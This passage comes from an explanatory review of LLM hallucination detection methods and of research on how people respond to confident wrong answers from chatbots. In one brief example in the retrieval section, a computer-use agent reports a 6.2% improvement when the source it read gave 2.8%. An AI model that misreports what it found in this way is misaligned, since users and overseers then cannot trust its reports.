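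| Evidence check, comparing both candidates | 0.987 | 0.926 |
| Keyword removal | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The evidence checks had the complete profiles of both scientists, which the other detectors did not. The researchers had written the questions from those profiles, so the profiles were certain to contain the deciding detail. Leading models answered almost every question correctly when given the same profiles, so the checker had a much easier task than the model it was checking. The score of 0.987 is roughly what a checker can achieve when it is given the answers. In ordinary use, someone first has to find a document that settles the question, and there may not be one. When Tong and colleagues applied the same kind of checker to school mathematics, its AUROC was 0.51 to 0.56.

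Keyword removal, which needs no profiles, takes out the words in the question that most affect the model's choice and checks how the model responds. The model tends to switch to the right answer if a misleading association caused an error, and to become unsure if its original answer was right. The method works best when the model has learned the facts, where the uncertainty methods did little better than chance. However, the detector needs labelled answers for training, access to the model's internals and, in its main form, an alternative answer to compare.

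### Fewer doubtful errors, more confident ones

Kim and colleagues found in an audit that 35% of papers define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and they argue that this definition will matter more as models improve. Models increasingly say "I don't know" when they are unsure, so the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty methods are least able to detect.

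The audit covered 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. The team also surveyed 24 first authors, and all but one said that research should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. A detector that mainly flags answers in which the model already admits doubt can therefore get a good published score without catching many confident errors.

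Kim and colleagues reworded questions that two small open models had got wrong. On 36% of them, the model stayed wrong under every rewording and never expressed doubt. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut that share to 4%. Seven existing uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors without the instruction and 50% of the few that remained with it, though results varied widely between detectors.

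These numbers support the argument, but they overstate how much doubt a user would see. A single "I don't know" under any rewording removed a question from the persistent group, so a user who asks only once may still get a confident wrong answer.

### Checking against something outside the model

Retrieval can catch an error no matter how confident the model is, because a checker compares the answer with a relevant document. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read a research abstract online and then reported an improvement of 6.2%, when the abstract gave 2.8%. The verifier caught this because it had a record of the page. Open web searches are less reliable. Obeso and colleagues used one to label invented details, and it missed about a fifth of the errors they had planted.

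Retrieved text can also contain the same errors as the model's answers. If a model learned a popular misconception from the web, a web search may well return pages that repeat it. A fact the model never learned may also be absent from the search results. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, though other methods corrected almost none.

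A second model is easier to arrange, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

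Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so the first model also accepts about half of the false claims that the second accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, on claims, half of them false. On three sets of questions, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The researchers could prove some of these shared errors without knowing any answers, because two models that both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 must both be wrong about one of the claims. But this test can't detect the error when both models consistently accept the same falsehood and reject the truth.

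Choosing a checker from another developer helped only a little, and it mattered less than the checker's accuracy. When the team read the models' verdicts with probes, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

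Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so this problem may grow as models improve.

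Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the law results, which count only models that had already answered incorrectly and had a short list of options to choose from. A second model often avoids the first model's error, but when it makes the same error, its agreement is misleading.

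Newer judges have the same weakness. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five specialised judging models with two versions of GPT-6. Most were less overconfident than GPT-6, but they still often made high-confidence mistakes when judging whether a response contained logical errors or failed to follow instructions. Passing uncertain cases to another judge brought limited gains on those two kinds of error, because the judges' mistakes overlapped.

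Tools and formal proofs don't rely on a model's memory. A short program that counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK returns one, even if a model is confident that there are two. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. But a model often translates the question into the program or theorem, and if it misreads the question, the tool will correctly solve the wrong problem. For example, a calculator would confirm that walking 50 metres to the car wash takes less than a minute, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

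### What the flags mean in use

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All answers | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, mark a real error. Reviewers may start to ignore flags if seven in ten are false alarms. The answers without a flag have an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% before flagging.

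The ten missed errors are unlikely to be typical of the 50. Suppose 15 of the 50 errors are self-consistent, and the detector catches 33 of the other 35 but only 7 of these 15. It still catches 40 in total, so its overall score is the same, but eight of the ten errors it misses are ones the model would repeat with confidence if the user asked again.

Many systems save money by sending only flagged answers to a search, a stronger model or a person for a second check. The ten missed errors never reach that check, however good it is. Finding them requires checking some unflagged answers too, and a random sample of 100 would contain about one of them.

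## How people respond to confident wrong answers

When automatic checks miss a confident error, only the reader can still catch it. That is often hard, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and experiments suggest that how an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared models' confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. The study had 301 American participants. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

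| Model and questions | Answers right | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey. The true gap between the models' scores and the readers' may be somewhat smaller than reported, because the paper's formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties. If the analysis used that formula, it lowered the readers' scores more than the models', since people often repeat round numbers, which creates ties.

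Readers were also poorly calibrated. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from overestimating the models. But the researchers had picked questions that spread the models' confidence over the whole scale, so the sample contained more doubtful answers than usual. Someone who expected a chatbot's ordinary accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. Gigerenzer and his colleagues made a similar argument about quizzes for people. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

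Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered each question themselves after reading the model's explanation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model.

### Longer answers and hedged answers

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and wording. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest replies gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

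Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies without reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also prefer longer explanations when they compare answers, so preference training may encourage models to write them.

The wording had a strong effect too. For all three models, readers trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am sure" most. The wording people saw was unrelated to the model's confidence, because the researchers showed every wording for every question. A press release from UC Irvine (2025) describes the two as linked, but the researchers made that link only afterwards, in their analysis, by keeping the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence and discarding the rest. If a model had given its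 answer a low probability, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure".

When the wording matched the models' confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was still better on both measures. The matching was simulated, so no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently reliable. People who used such a model might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

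Matched wording didn't make the participants' own multiple-choice answers more accurate. They were better at recognising which answers to doubt, but they didn't know the correct ones. Outside the experiment, a person who doubts an answer can look it up, so a good hedge may help more there than these results suggest.

### Strong wording in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to express certainty or doubt in their answers. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and strongly worded, for example "I am 100% sure it is". About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with rates from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The figures for the two Llama 3.1 models were 39% and 49%.

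The team then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on confidently worded replies 65% of the time.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
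| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| The two multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the overreliance risk. It is calculated from errors on one set of questions and reliance measured on another. Participants never saw a complete answer, so the figure does not show what people did with wrong answers. It applies only to strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English.

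Relying on a strongly worded answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In English, 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, and people relied on strong wording only 66% of the time. Whether they relied on it too much depends on how long it takes to look up the answer and how much harm an error would do.

The comparison between languages is more informative because the same people took part in both languages. Japanese speakers were more likely to rely on a reply in Japanese than in English, even when it contained a hedge. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, but readers also discount those hedges more. Developers therefore can't assume a warning that works in English will work in translation.

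Removing strong wording from a model's answers may not make people rely on them less. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. Models usually give plain replies when nobody asks them to express confidence.

### When the advice is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to bad AI advice when they are free not to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers and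 others had no AI.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI available, the rates were 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added a payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants had to ask for the AI's answer in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

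| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

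Only Study 2 measured participants' confidence. Among unpaid participants, average confidence on a 0-to-100 scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If these ratings are read as probabilities, the group without AI was overconfident by about 2 points and the group with AI by about 66. The abstract's claim that confidence nearly doubled is true of the paid groups, where it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

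Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only for people who were more than 50% sure. In Study 3, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, which would mean a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents. Payment made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

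Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. If chatbots had usually given them good answers in the past, following one here was reasonable, just as it is reasonable to guess that a city with a football team is larger than one without. The experiments therefore show how much wrong advice can harm people who trust it, but not whether people trust AI more than its usual accuracy justifies. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested advice that is mostly right.

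The effect of payment is better evidence that some of the trust was careless. Both groups received the same advice, so the paid participants must have drawn on knowledge or doubts that the unpaid participants had but didn't use.

### Whether showing confidence helps

Showing a model's confidence could help people reject its errors, but it could also lead them to reject right answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured both effects in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice they believed came from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had written the advice and labels in advance, and half of the advice was wrong.

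On eight of the 20 puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice, compared with only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the label was misleading. Advice on the other five was labelled medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels well calibrated, but the labels also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real model's confidence does. Users should therefore not expect the 20-point gain from a model that is merely well calibrated. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the gain.

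The next table shows how people responded to each label. The first row compares how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one with how often they kept their own. The second row compares how often they kept a wrong answer with how often they switched to the AI's right one. Both rows give odds ratios, and a value above 1 means people made the harmful choice more often than the helpful one.

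| | High confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rejected right advice | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

A low-confidence label made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also much more likely to reject correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was misleading. The results could also be explained by people simply following confident advice more often, whether or not it was right.

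The value of a hedge therefore depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, because a reader who ignores every hedged answer also loses the right ones among them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. A developer who withheld enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% would also withhold more than half of the right ones. Users would then get fewer than 400 answers to 1,000 questions.

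Withholding some answers also changes how people treat the answers they still get. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues' *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision, and the other got it on only some. The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same, so better advice can't explain the results.

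When an AI withheld some of its advice, people who considered themselves experts became more likely to accept the rest, while other people tended to become less likely to accept it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, because withholding advice seemed to reduce the work self-described experts did in repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment. All the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it helped. If a model sometimes makes confident errors, the same effect could make those errors more persuasive, because users may assume that the model withholds advice when its confidence is low.

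Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. Fregosi's participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings differed much less between advice with fitting confidence labels and advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09).

### Who checks

Readers who can't tell whether an answer is right from how it sounds can still check it, but many don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that some always checked its answers and others never did. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be partly because careful people consult more sources.

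McVerry (2026) describes a similar effect of tone in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Researchers at Penn State had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question, and the chatbot gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half of the participants did when they had the chance.

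The icon's failure isn't surprising, because a warning that appears with every answer can't help anyone tell which ones are wrong. The checking button did better because it gave people evidence about the particular claim. But everything the chatbot said in this experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. An experiment that mixed true and false answers would show whether the button also made people doubt the true ones.

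### Daily tests of chatbots in use

Researchers choose the errors that participants see in experiments, so tests of public chatbots give a better idea of the errors that people may meet. In 2026, fact checkers at Full Fact, a British charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims connected with some of the more sensitive questions.

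The chatbots' mistakes were often hard for a reader to notice. Some chatbots gave old rules or figures as if they were current. Several described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Someone who asks about their rights may not know that the rules differ between England and Scotland, and would not learn this from a fluent answer that leaves it out.

Full Fact's results don't show how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use, because they cover only 22 questions, which the charity chose for their public importance. Asking these every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. Repeating the questions shows how consistent the chatbots are, but it can't reveal that a figure is outdated if a chatbot gives the same one every day.

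The charity also scored whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty, but this measures their wording, not their token probabilities.

### Invented cases in court

Some people include a model's inventions in court filings. In 2023 a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports that the people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots.

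An invented case should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for it in court records. Filings that cite invented cases suggest that people often miss errors because they don't check, even when checking is easy. But the database of these filings can't show how common this is, because it leaves out people who found and removed an invented case before filing.

The total also depends on what counts as a case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee also counts suspected cases, and it reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

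Calculating an error rate from the 2,184 recorded cases would require knowing how many filings people had prepared with AI. The cases would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, but about 0.02% of ten million. Even with the correct total, the result would be a rate of detected failures rather than model errors, because one filing can contain many invented citations and courts will miss some filings altogether. The number of recorded cases can also rise while models improve, if more people use them or judges check more carefully.

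These cases provide even less evidence of how confident the model was. A court usually sees the filing, not the conversation that produced it, so it can't tell whether the chatbot stated the invented case flatly or added a warning that the user ignored or deleted. Even a full transcript would show only the chatbot's wording, which may not reflect the model's confidence.
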